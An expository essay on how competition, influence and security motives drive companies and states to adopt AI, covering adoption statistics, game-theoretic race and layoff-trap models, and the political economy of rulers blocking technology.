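# Competitive Advantage, Influence and Security as Drivers of AI Adoption by Companies and States

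## What it means to adopt AI for advantage, influence or security

Companies and governments that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often name a rival as the reason. For example, a bank expects another bank to cut its costs with AI, or a defence ministry expects an enemy to field better drones. It is unclear how much rivals drive the decision, since an organisation may have other reasons to want new software. It is also unclear whether adopting AI in response to rivals gives more power to the people, firms and states that already had it. Both questions depend on distinctions that everyday talk about "using AI" tends to blur.

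### Invention, purchase, adoption and diffusion

Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write and answer questions. Purchase gives an organisation the right to use a product built on that method. Adoption means putting the technology to regular use, and diffusion is the spread of that use across many firms, agencies or countries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make similar distinctions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and add innovation, the building of products, as a step between invention and use. They argue that even a free product that reaches everyone overnight takes time to adopt, because people must change their habits and learn where it fails. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text,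 images or code), but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Some researchers also use "adoption" to mean buying a tool. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish an organisation's choice to procure and deploy a tool from a professional's voluntary and consistent use of it. In 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, they found many reasons why a professional might not use an available tool, including doubts about its accuracy and fear of liability for its mistakes. Regular use is what matters for competitive advantage, because a firm gains no edge from a licence that nobody uses.

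Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, shows how wide the gap between buying AI and using it can be in business. Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats among 450 million commercial subscribers in January 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). An estimate in Digital Trends puts the paid product's weekly users at 4 to 6 million. Microsoft's leaders have warned that many employees at large companies that pay for Copilot hardly use the AI features, Aaron Holmes reported for The Information.

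The US Army's example, predictive maintenance, is older. It uses data from a vehicle or aircraft to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it in time. Defense News (2022) linked the growing interest in it to machine learning, but the Defense Department issued its first policy on the technique in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the armed services had pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on the forecasts. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) also records that the Army named a responsible office and approved a plan in 2024, but expected its first full programmes only in fiscal year 2027.

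A purchase can end with no adoption at all, so counting orders can overstate adoption. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets, which are not strictly AI, and GAO reported in June 2026 that they would go into storage. Soldiers had complained of headaches and neck strain. The Army told Task & Purpose that it decided against fielding the headsets after soldiers' feedback, but it had already completed the purchase by then (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*).

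### Why a general-purpose technology takes so long

Electricity, steam and computers changed many kinds of work at once. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, called such technologies general-purpose and gave them three traits. Many industries use them, they have room to keep improving, and each improvement makes research in the industries that use them more productive. A better electric motor, for instance, makes it worth designing new machine tools around it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, contrast general-purpose technologies with ordinary innovations, whose contribution to productivity growth fades once everyone who wants them has them. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a general-purpose technology?*, concluded from early evidence that generative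 AI appears to have all three traits.

Such a technology takes years of reorganisation to use well. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which draws on the work of the economic historian Paul David.

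Armies face the same delay. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon, and uses the aircraft carrier as a warning. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval war. A rival's purchase of AI is therefore a poor sign of its strength, although a nervous government or board may still react to the purchase.

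### The three motives

Competitive advantage is a gain over rivals in a market or a war. An insurer seeks it by settling claims with a language model so that it can charge less than other insurers. Ukraine's forces seek it by developing AI-driven drones and other unmanned systems to fight more effectively while exposing fewer soldiers, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. These systems are only partly autonomous, and human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage a target.

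Influence is power over what others do. A social media company exercises it when it uses AI to choose which posts people see, and a government seeks it when it uses a language model to write messages for voters in another country. Control over the supply of AI also gives influence. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, warns that developers may offer their most capable models only to some customers. Countries that depend on imported AI services are also exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls.

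Security is protection from attack, coercion or loss of office. A company may use AI to detect intruders in its network. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security uses a system that flags unusual network activity and licenses face-matching software to check travellers at airports. A ruler who has AI search citizens' messages for signs of protest is guarding against loss of office, but this may not make the country safer. A chief executive who buys AI to calm an impatient board has a similar but milder motive.

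The motives overlap, so nobody can tell from a list of purchases why they were made. Ukraine's drones, for example, bring advantage in battle and also protect the country from conquest.

### Other explanations, and a test

The simplest explanation for adoption other than rivalry is that the tool saves more than it costs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described loading papers into an AI tool and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). This is an advocate's illustration, not a measured result. But Congress required about 1,400 such reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and a saving on that scale would be welcome even if the United States had no rivals.

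Managers also follow fashion. An executive who cannot tell whether AI will help may copy an admired company, because boards seldom punish a manager for doing what everyone else does. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) described companies that had rushed into AI and then faced rising bills and uncertain gains. One consultant's client spent half a billion dollars in a month after setting no limits on employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Such haste is equally consistent with following fashion and fearing competitors.

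Sometimes vendors push AI adoption. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance. Officials told GAO that the vendor had added a chatbot the agency had not required. Holmes found that Microsoft has offered some large customers money for staff training when they buy many Copilot seats, and that it made such an arrangement for public employees in North Carolina. The city of Raleigh agreed to buy around 200 seats, though it had no obvious rival to compete with.

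Finally, leaders may cite rivals to justify what they want anyway, such as a larger budget or lighter regulation. Stated reasons for AI decisions generally deserve some suspicion. Companies have blamed layoffs on AI's ability to do the work, yet Anuj Kapur, who runs the software company CloudBees, suggested to Axios that some may be cutting staff to pay their AI bills. Horowitz opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". A president may say so from conviction or to win money for a programme. Horowitz then compares American military talk about AI with actual investment, which is a sensible check because leaders can make speeches without committing money.

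A simple inequality separates rivalry from other reasons for adopting AI. Let *B* be what an organisation gains from a tool whatever its rivals do, and *C* the total expense and effort of adopting it, including reorganisation. Let *R* be the extra gain, or the loss avoided, because a rival has the tool or may soon have it. An organisation that weighs these things adopts when *B* + *R* is greater than *C*. If *B* alone exceeds *C*, it would have adopted anyway, and rivalry can at most have changed the timing. Rivalry determines whether it adopts only if *B* is less than *C* and *R* makes up the difference. Adoption that rises with rivalry while *B* and *C* stay the same is therefore evidence that rivalry is driving it.

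| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Adoption rises after a rival enters the market or arms, at unchanged cost and usefulness | Monopolies and unthreatened states adopt just as fast |
| The tool pays for itself | Adoption follows price and quality | Adoption jumps with no change in either |
| Fashion | Organisations copy admired names, even from unrelated markets, and buy more than they use | Organisations skip popular tools that do not suit them |
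| Supplier push | Adoption follows discounts, bundles and free training | Buyers set out their needs before any vendor approached them |
| Pretext | Plans predate the rival's advance and survive its retreat | Plans shrink when the rival weakens |

In practice, cost and usefulness seldom stay constant. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. This gave every firm in an industry a reason to buy at about the same time, which looks much like a race from outside. A war also raises the threat a state faces and the usefulness of drones at the same time.

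The Pentagon's user counts have this problem. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. Michael attributed the low starting figure to unclear rules and to staff not knowing where to find the tools. In other words, the department had lowered *C*, but the user count doesn't show whether *R* changed too.

*R* can also be negative, when fear of a rival slows adoption. For example, a government may turn down a useful model because a hostile state's companies built it.

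Whether *R* or *B* drives adoption matters for policy. If *R* does, rivals might all be better off holding back, provided they could trust one another to do so. If *B* does, an agreement to hold back would be much harder to keep, because each rival would have to give up something it wants for its own sake.

### Who holds the power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, a few American companies build the strongest models, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but only 8 offered the best performance available at a given price. The users are far more varied, from schoolchildren and programmers to government departments. The Defense Department, which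 the administration calls the War Department, opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025, hoping to create an "AI-first" workforce (War Department, 2025). When it announced at the end of August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, it counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

Concentration of power is a rise in the share of economic, military or political control held by a few people, firms or states. Among firms, concentration varies by market. Leadership in AI models changes every few months, according to the OECD, but in 2023 three companies had 74 percent of the world market for cloud computing, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. A new model developer may take customers from an older one and still rent its computers from the same three cloud companies.

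The United States and China produce the vast majority of leading AI models. Other countries can still become more productive by adopting these models, but most of the profit from developing AI goes elsewhere.

Market shares cannot measure how concentrated power is within a state, such as between a president and a legislature or between a security service and the citizens it watches. Concentration within states and concentration among them can move in opposite directions. For example, cheap open-weight models might narrow the gap between rich and poor states while giving each government more control over its own people.

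Existing elites are the people and organisations that hold political, military or economic power before a technology arrives, such as a ruling party, a general staff or a dominant bank. They usually have the money to buy the technology first, but they may also have the most to lose from using it well. A new way of fighting can upset the standing of fighter pilots, for instance, whom Horowitz cites as an elite within an air force.

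## Theory: how rivalry pushes firms and states to adopt

Political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism holds that economic and military competition determines which technologies and institutions survive over the long run. For example, an air force whose fighter pilots dislike drones can put off using them for years if nobody attacks it, but the pilots' objections matter much less once a neighbour with better drones attacks.

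### Selection over centuries

The argument is that competition between societies works like natural selection. Societies try out different combinations of technology and ways of organising work and war, and some combinations bring more wealth or military strength than others. Societies without the stronger combinations lose markets, territory or independence unless they copy them in time. After many rounds, the surviving societies have much in common, including some technologies that most of their members never wanted.

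Rivalry pushes firms and states to adopt a technology only if competition is fierce enough that weak performers lose something they value, and if the technology greatly affects wealth or strength. A legally protected monopoly, or an island state without strong neighbours, can ignore a useful technology for generations. In a related formal model by Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, governments adopt technology more readily when the international system is more competitive.

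The theory also works only over long periods. Many historians stress that people choose and shape their technologies, and Dafoe replies that both views can be right at different scales. The British navy, for example, chose to use its early aircraft carriers mainly for spotter planes. Competition did not force that choice, and a theory of selection could at most have predicted that navies would stop using carriers this way after a war had shown what else they could do. Similarly, habit, budgets and personalities can easily decide whether a ministry buys a language model this year.

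Even over centuries, selection explains little about motives. If AI cuts costs, it helps a bank survive whether the bank bought it out of fear of competitors or because it was fashionable. So even if every surviving bank uses AI, that is not evidence that rivalry drove the purchases. The theory also becomes circular if the only evidence of a technology's advantage is that its users survived, because no historical case could then disprove it. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of advantage, such as output per worker or losses in battle.

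Selection works only if some competitors survive while others fail, so it cannot correct a mistake that ruins all of them at once. Economists have built several models of AI in which rivals knowingly make such a mistake.

### A trap for firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI even though they all foresee that the layoffs will lose them customers. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving in wages. Its former workers then spend less, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

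In a simplified version, ten identical firms each employ one worker at a wage of 10. AI can do each job for 7, saving 3. Workers spend their entire wage on the ten firms' products, and a dismissed worker finds no other income, so each dismissal cuts the firms' combined sales by 10. This loss is split equally, so each firm loses 1. The firm that automates therefore gains 3 − 1 = 2, while the other nine lose a total of 9. Together, the ten firms are 7 worse off.

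| Other firms that automate | Change in a firm's profit if it keeps its worker | Change in its profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2 |
| Five | −5 | −3 |
| All nine | −9 | −7 |

Automating leaves the firm 2 better off in every row. But if all ten firms automate, each ends up 7 worse off than if none had, a total loss of 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperated. Promises to keep their workers would not solve the problem, because each firm would still gain 2 by breaking its promise.

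Whether firms automate depends on how many there are. With three firms, each would bear a third of the lost sales, or 3.33, which is more than the saving, so none would automate. With four, each would bear 2.5, which is less than the saving, so all would automate. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate.

However, rivals matter in this example only because they absorb most of the damage. The rivalry term *R* in the inequality *B* + *R* > *C* is zero, because the firm gains the same 2 whether or not its rivals have AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a more familiar kind of rivalry in an extension where AI also produces more than a worker does. Each firm then automates partly to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when all of them do it, so better AI makes the excess automation worse.

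In the full model, a firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Let *s* be the saving per automated task, *d* the demand lost per automated task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which difficulty rises. As long as the results lie between zero and one, a firm automates the fraction (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k*, while the fraction that maximises the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *d*)/*k*. The gap is *d*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry and dismissed workers recover 30 percent of their lost income. With very many firms, each then automates twice the fraction that would maximise their joint profit.

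The basic model assumes one industry, one period, identical firms, fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In extensions that relax several of these assumptions, falling wages and spending by owners make the gap smaller, and free entry of new firms can make it larger.

The assumption about workers' spending is more doubtful. Bank clerks spend little of their pay at banks, so a loss as large as 10 is more plausible for a whole economy than for a single industry. Re-employment matters just as much, because if dismissed workers in the example soon recovered 80 percent of their income, the demand loss would be only 2. That is less than the saving of 3, so all ten firms would profit from automating together. The paper acknowledges that layoffs have not reached the scale its mechanism needs, and suggests looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs,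 since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

The proposed remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on others, which is 9 in the example. A firm would then lose 7 by automating, the same as the ten firms' combined loss, so it would keep its worker. A universal basic income would not change the decision, because it adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm automates. Nor would a tax on profits, because it takes the same proportion either way. Retraining helps by reducing the demand loss, and if dismissed workers moved into better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. To apply the automation tax, the government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms could avoid it by moving the work abroad.

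Firms may also save money by not checking what their AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. A firm that skips verification keeps the gain but leaves part of the risk to everyone else. This resembles the layoff trap, except that the shared loss may never occur.

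### Racing when a disaster would hurt everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of how rivalry can lead developers to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model concerns invention rather than adoption, but a military faces a similar choice when it can field a system sooner by testing it less.

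Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on enmity. At enmity 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

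The model covers three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody's capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
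|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Extra teams raise the risk in the first column because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own poor precautions. A small cut in safety still improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

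Surprisingly, teams have less reason to reduce safety when they cannot see how close the race is. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leading team sets its safety equal to its lead. A lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a team that leads by 1 or more can choose complete safety. The danger is therefore greatest in close races.

There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. The race can also be safer with public information than with private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

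Unlike the firms in the layoff example, these teams respond to each other. A rival close behind gives the leader a reason to take risks that it would not take alone, so *R* is large. This effect depends on the prize going to whoever finishes first. If second place were worth nearly as much, enmity would in effect be close to zero and the incentive to hurry would mostly disappear. Researchers have used laboratory games to study whether people behave this way.

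*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of each incentive to race separately. In the paper, three AI companies go through a "takeoff" period, which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster research gets a company to the end of takeoff sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three.

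In the main scenario, the racing labs use half their computing power for this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would use 0.06 percent of their computing power and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again make up for the delayed profits, 0.50 arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership.

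The 7.5 is less informative than it looks because Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The figure is therefore whatever the other motives leave unexplained. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data.

The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If labs instead counted the full hazard of their own research but kept competing, the chance would fall to 33 percent, or 61 percent of that reduction. The two effects overlap because labs race this fast only when both causes are present. Averaged over both orders,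 the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk. In a milder scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the main cause.

One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Extra safety work also helps less than one might expect, because labs respond to it by racing faster. When every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. For this reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its speed.

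In the model, labs would also slow to the common pace if each published all its research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### When a state would rather stop

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, the worst outcome is a payoff of zero. A lab in Gan's model has good reason to take risks because it can lose only its business, and harm to the public does not enter its calculation. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model also has good reason to take risks at maximum enmity, when it regards a global disaster as no worse than a rival's success.

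*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It studies two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Each state can race, which is faster but carries a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI if it wins, or pause and take full precautions. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control harms both states by an amount *L*, which can be far larger than 1.

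Two thresholds follow from their formulas for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, when there is little uncertainty about the technology:

- If *L* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. The authors call this world Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and the states' trust in each other decides between them.
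- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races.

A joint moratorium can serve a state's own interest once loss of control would be about 1.6 times as bad for it as a safe victory would be good. A government that takes human extinction seriously would easily meet this condition, but it would have to fear loss of control much more to pause alone.

The thresholds also depend on how much the winner gains. If a safe loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The winner's gain is a central issue in an earlier paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which questions whether the first state to build such an AI would gain a decisive advantage. A state with a large lead may prefer to pause, while a weaker state that would probably lose a careful contest sees racing as its only chance. With a lead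 of 0.2 on the model's capability scale, where racing is worth 0.15, this happens when *L* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

The word "moratorium" overstates the result. When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, and does so safely, so the states are choosing between careful and careless development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Under such a ban, it might be decades before anyone collects the prize, so states would give up more than they do in the model. Roussel and colleagues also note that a pause may fail for practical reasons even when it serves both sides, for example because neither can verify that the other has stopped.

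Some argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But polls are weak evidence of what governments believe, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The middle range, where each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, and a second arms in response because it cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack. Both may end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Reassurance can help in this situation, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. There, each side would take advantage even if it were certain the other would hold back, so only a change in the payoffs will help.

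Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this idea to the United States and China. They warn that a state which starts a race may lose it, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. They argue that AI makes the security dilemma worse because inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. Each side may misjudge the balance of power, or fear that the other will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. Other scholars doubt that any advantage would be so large. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase a lead quickly.

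Much then depends on China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race could provoke it into starting. Supporters of racing point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not government policy, but an American official might reasonably hesitate to rely on that distinction. In the model, a state that expects its rival to race regardless should pause only if *L* is above the higher threshold.

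This gives ordinary users of AI little reason to wait. An insurer that settles claims with a faulty language model may lose money and customers, but it will not ruin the other insurers. The case for mutual restraint depends on a shared loss that outweighs the prize, so it applies to far fewer decisions than are described as a "race".

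## Theory: when those in power adopt a technology and when they block it

The race models in the previous section treat each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a ruler or a small group decides, and a technology that makes the country richer or safer may also make them easier to remove from power. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call rulers' resulting reluctance to allow a technology the political replacement effect. They took the name from Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product partly replaces the monopolist's existing profits.

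### A simplified example

This one-period example leaves out most of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A ruler collects revenue of 1 if still in office at the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. A new technology would raise that revenue to 1.2.

Without the technology, the ruler has a 0.9 chance of staying in office, so the expected revenue is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If adoption lowers that chance to 0.6, the expected revenue is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the ruler blocks the technology. The ruler would adopt it only if the chance of staying in office afterward were at least 0.75.

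Now suppose that a hostile neighbour may invade a country without the technology. The ruler's chance of staying in office then falls to 0.5 without the technology but remains 0.6 with it. The ruler now adopts, because 0.72 is more than 0.5. The technology is as dangerous to the ruler at home as before, but refusing it has become more dangerous.

### The full model

In the full model, the ruler's chances of staying in power depend on what citizens decide. Citizens produce output *A*, and the ruler taxes a fixed share of it. The new technology raises output to *αA*, where *α* is greater than 1, and costs nothing to introduce. In each period, the ruler first adopts or blocks the technology. Everyone then learns how much it would cost to replace the ruler, and the citizens decide whether to do so. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because the citizens have already made their choice for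 that period.

The cost of replacing the ruler is a share of output, *z* if the ruler has blocked the technology and *z′* if the ruler has adopted it. This cost comes from the disruption of a revolt or a change of government, but it can be negative, for example when the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains from the removal alone.

If the ruler adopts the technology, citizens will have it whoever rules, so they replace the ruler only if *z′* is below 0. If the ruler blocks it, a new ruler would bring citizens an extra *α* − 1 in output, so they replace the old one if *z* is below *α* − 1. Blocking therefore makes a ruler less popular, and it helps the ruler stay in power only if adoption would make the ruler much easier to replace.

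Acemoglu and Robinson suggest three reasons why a new technology might weaken a ruler's hold on power. It can enrich a competing group, such as factory owners, who then use their money to gain power. It can also cause unrest in unexpected places. For example, a ruler with ten regiments who knows that two of the country's five regions are rebellious can send five regiments to each. If the technology changes who is discontented, and the ruler can no longer tell where a revolt will start, the regiments have to cover all five regions, with only two in each. Finally, a ruler who has survived until now is probably suited to present conditions and may not be suited to new ones.

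Both costs are partly random. In the model, *z′* is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of a number *μ*, which measures the ruler's security, and *z* anywhere within 0.5 of *γμ*. The number *γ* is at least 1, and a higher *γ* means that adoption destroys more of the ruler's security. The ruler's chances of staying in office are then:

- 0.5 + *μ* with adoption
- 0.5 + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) with blocking

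Both chances are limited to the range from 0 to 1. The value of holding office is proportional to output, so the ruler adopts when *α* times the chance with adoption is at least the chance with blocking. The table applies this rule to a technology that raises output by 20 percent (*α* = 1.2) when *γ* is 3.

| Ruler's security (*μ*) | Chance of staying in office if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler adopts | Chance with adoption × 1.2 | Choice |
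|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Adopt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.84 | Block |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Block |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.08 | Adopt |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | Adopt |

Rulers who face strong competition adopt the technology because citizens would probably remove them for refusing. Very secure rulers adopt it because they can take the extra revenue at little risk. Those in between, with *μ* from about 0.17 to 0.33, block it because they are fairly safe without it and would be much less safe with it.

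Very secure rulers adopt only because the probability of staying in office cannot exceed 1. Once rulers are certain to stay if they block, more security raises only their chance of staying if they adopt. Acemoglu and Robinson also give a shorter condition for blocking, *γ* > *α* + 1.5(*α* − 1)/*μ*, which leaves out this limit. It gives the correct lower threshold of 0.17 but wrongly implies that the ruler with a security of 0.4 would block.

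The model is built on the assumption that adoption can weaken rulers. If *γ* were 1, no ruler would ever block a new technology. How often new technologies threaten rulers therefore has to be learned from historical evidence rather than from the model.

The theory is also hard to test, because both very secure and very insecure rulers may adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Robinson class the landowning elites of nineteenth-century Britain, and later Germany, as secure, and American politicians as exposed to strong competition. They class the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who resisted railways, as partly secure. They call these readings speculative and say that firmer conclusions need statistical tests. A fair test would have to measure each ruler's security before the decision, since otherwise a researcher could choose whichever level fits the outcome.

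### Why citizens cannot buy the ruler's consent

When a ruler blocks a technology, the country loses output that the ruler and citizens could have shared. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will agree to a deal that captures such gains. Citizens could offer the ruler a generous pension in return for allowing the technology, and both sides would be better off.

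However, the ruler would need the pension only after losing office, and by then would have no power to collect it. Citizens who already had the technology would have little reason to keep paying. An ordinary creditor can go to court, but Acemoglu notes in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem* that no outside agency can force those who hold political power to keep their promises. If citizens paid in advance, the ruler would still be in power and could take the money and block the technology anyway.

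Constitutional guarantees offer only partial protection. Before Zimbabwe's independence in 1980, the white minority secured a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament for seven years. Robert Mugabe's government abolished those seats in 1987, as soon as the constitution allowed. Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet had more success. His seat in the senate gave him immunity from prosecution in Chile, but it did not protect him when he travelled abroad.

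Some experimental evidence supports the argument. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves to promises, even when using them required redistributing political power. Players in a laboratory don't risk prison or exile, though, so a real ruler would probably want much stronger guarantees.

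### Income from office and threats from abroad

A ruler has more reason to block a technology when holding office brings a large income that the technology would not increase, such as oil revenue. Economists call such income a rent. Suppose that adoption raises tax revenue from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the ruler's chance of staying in office only from 0.9 to 0.8. With tax revenue alone, adoption is worth 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and blocking is worth 0.9, so the ruler adopts. If office also brings a rent of 1, adoption is worth 2.2 × 0.8 = 1.76 and blocking is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the ruler blocks because losing office would now mean losing a larger income.

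A better-educated workforce has the opposite effect, because it produces more with the new technology. Blocking may also end by itself. Each time citizens replace a ruler, the successor adopts the new technology, so output grows while the rent stays the same. Eventually the rent may be so small relative to output that established rulers adopt too.

The effect of patience is less clear. In Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), an elite that adopts a technology gains immediately but then runs a single risk of losing power for good. Suppose it earns 1 a year now, would earn 1.2 with the technology and 0.4 after losing power, and the risk is 30 percent. It blocks the technology if it values income next year at more than 83 percent of the same income this year, so patient elites block more often. In the basic 2006 model, patience makes no difference because it raises the value of adopting and of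 blocking in the same proportion.

A foreign threat makes adoption more attractive, but by less than the simplified example suggests. That example assumed that the technology protects the ruler completely from invasion. In the full model, a richer country is harder to conquer but can still be conquered, so the threat lowers the ruler's chances of staying in power with or without the technology.

If a threat of invasion cuts the ruler's chance of staying in office without the technology from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of avoiding invasion must be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With the technology, that probability is 1.2 times as high, or 0.67, so the ruler's chance of staying in office falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4. Adoption is then worth 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from blocking, so the ruler still blocks.

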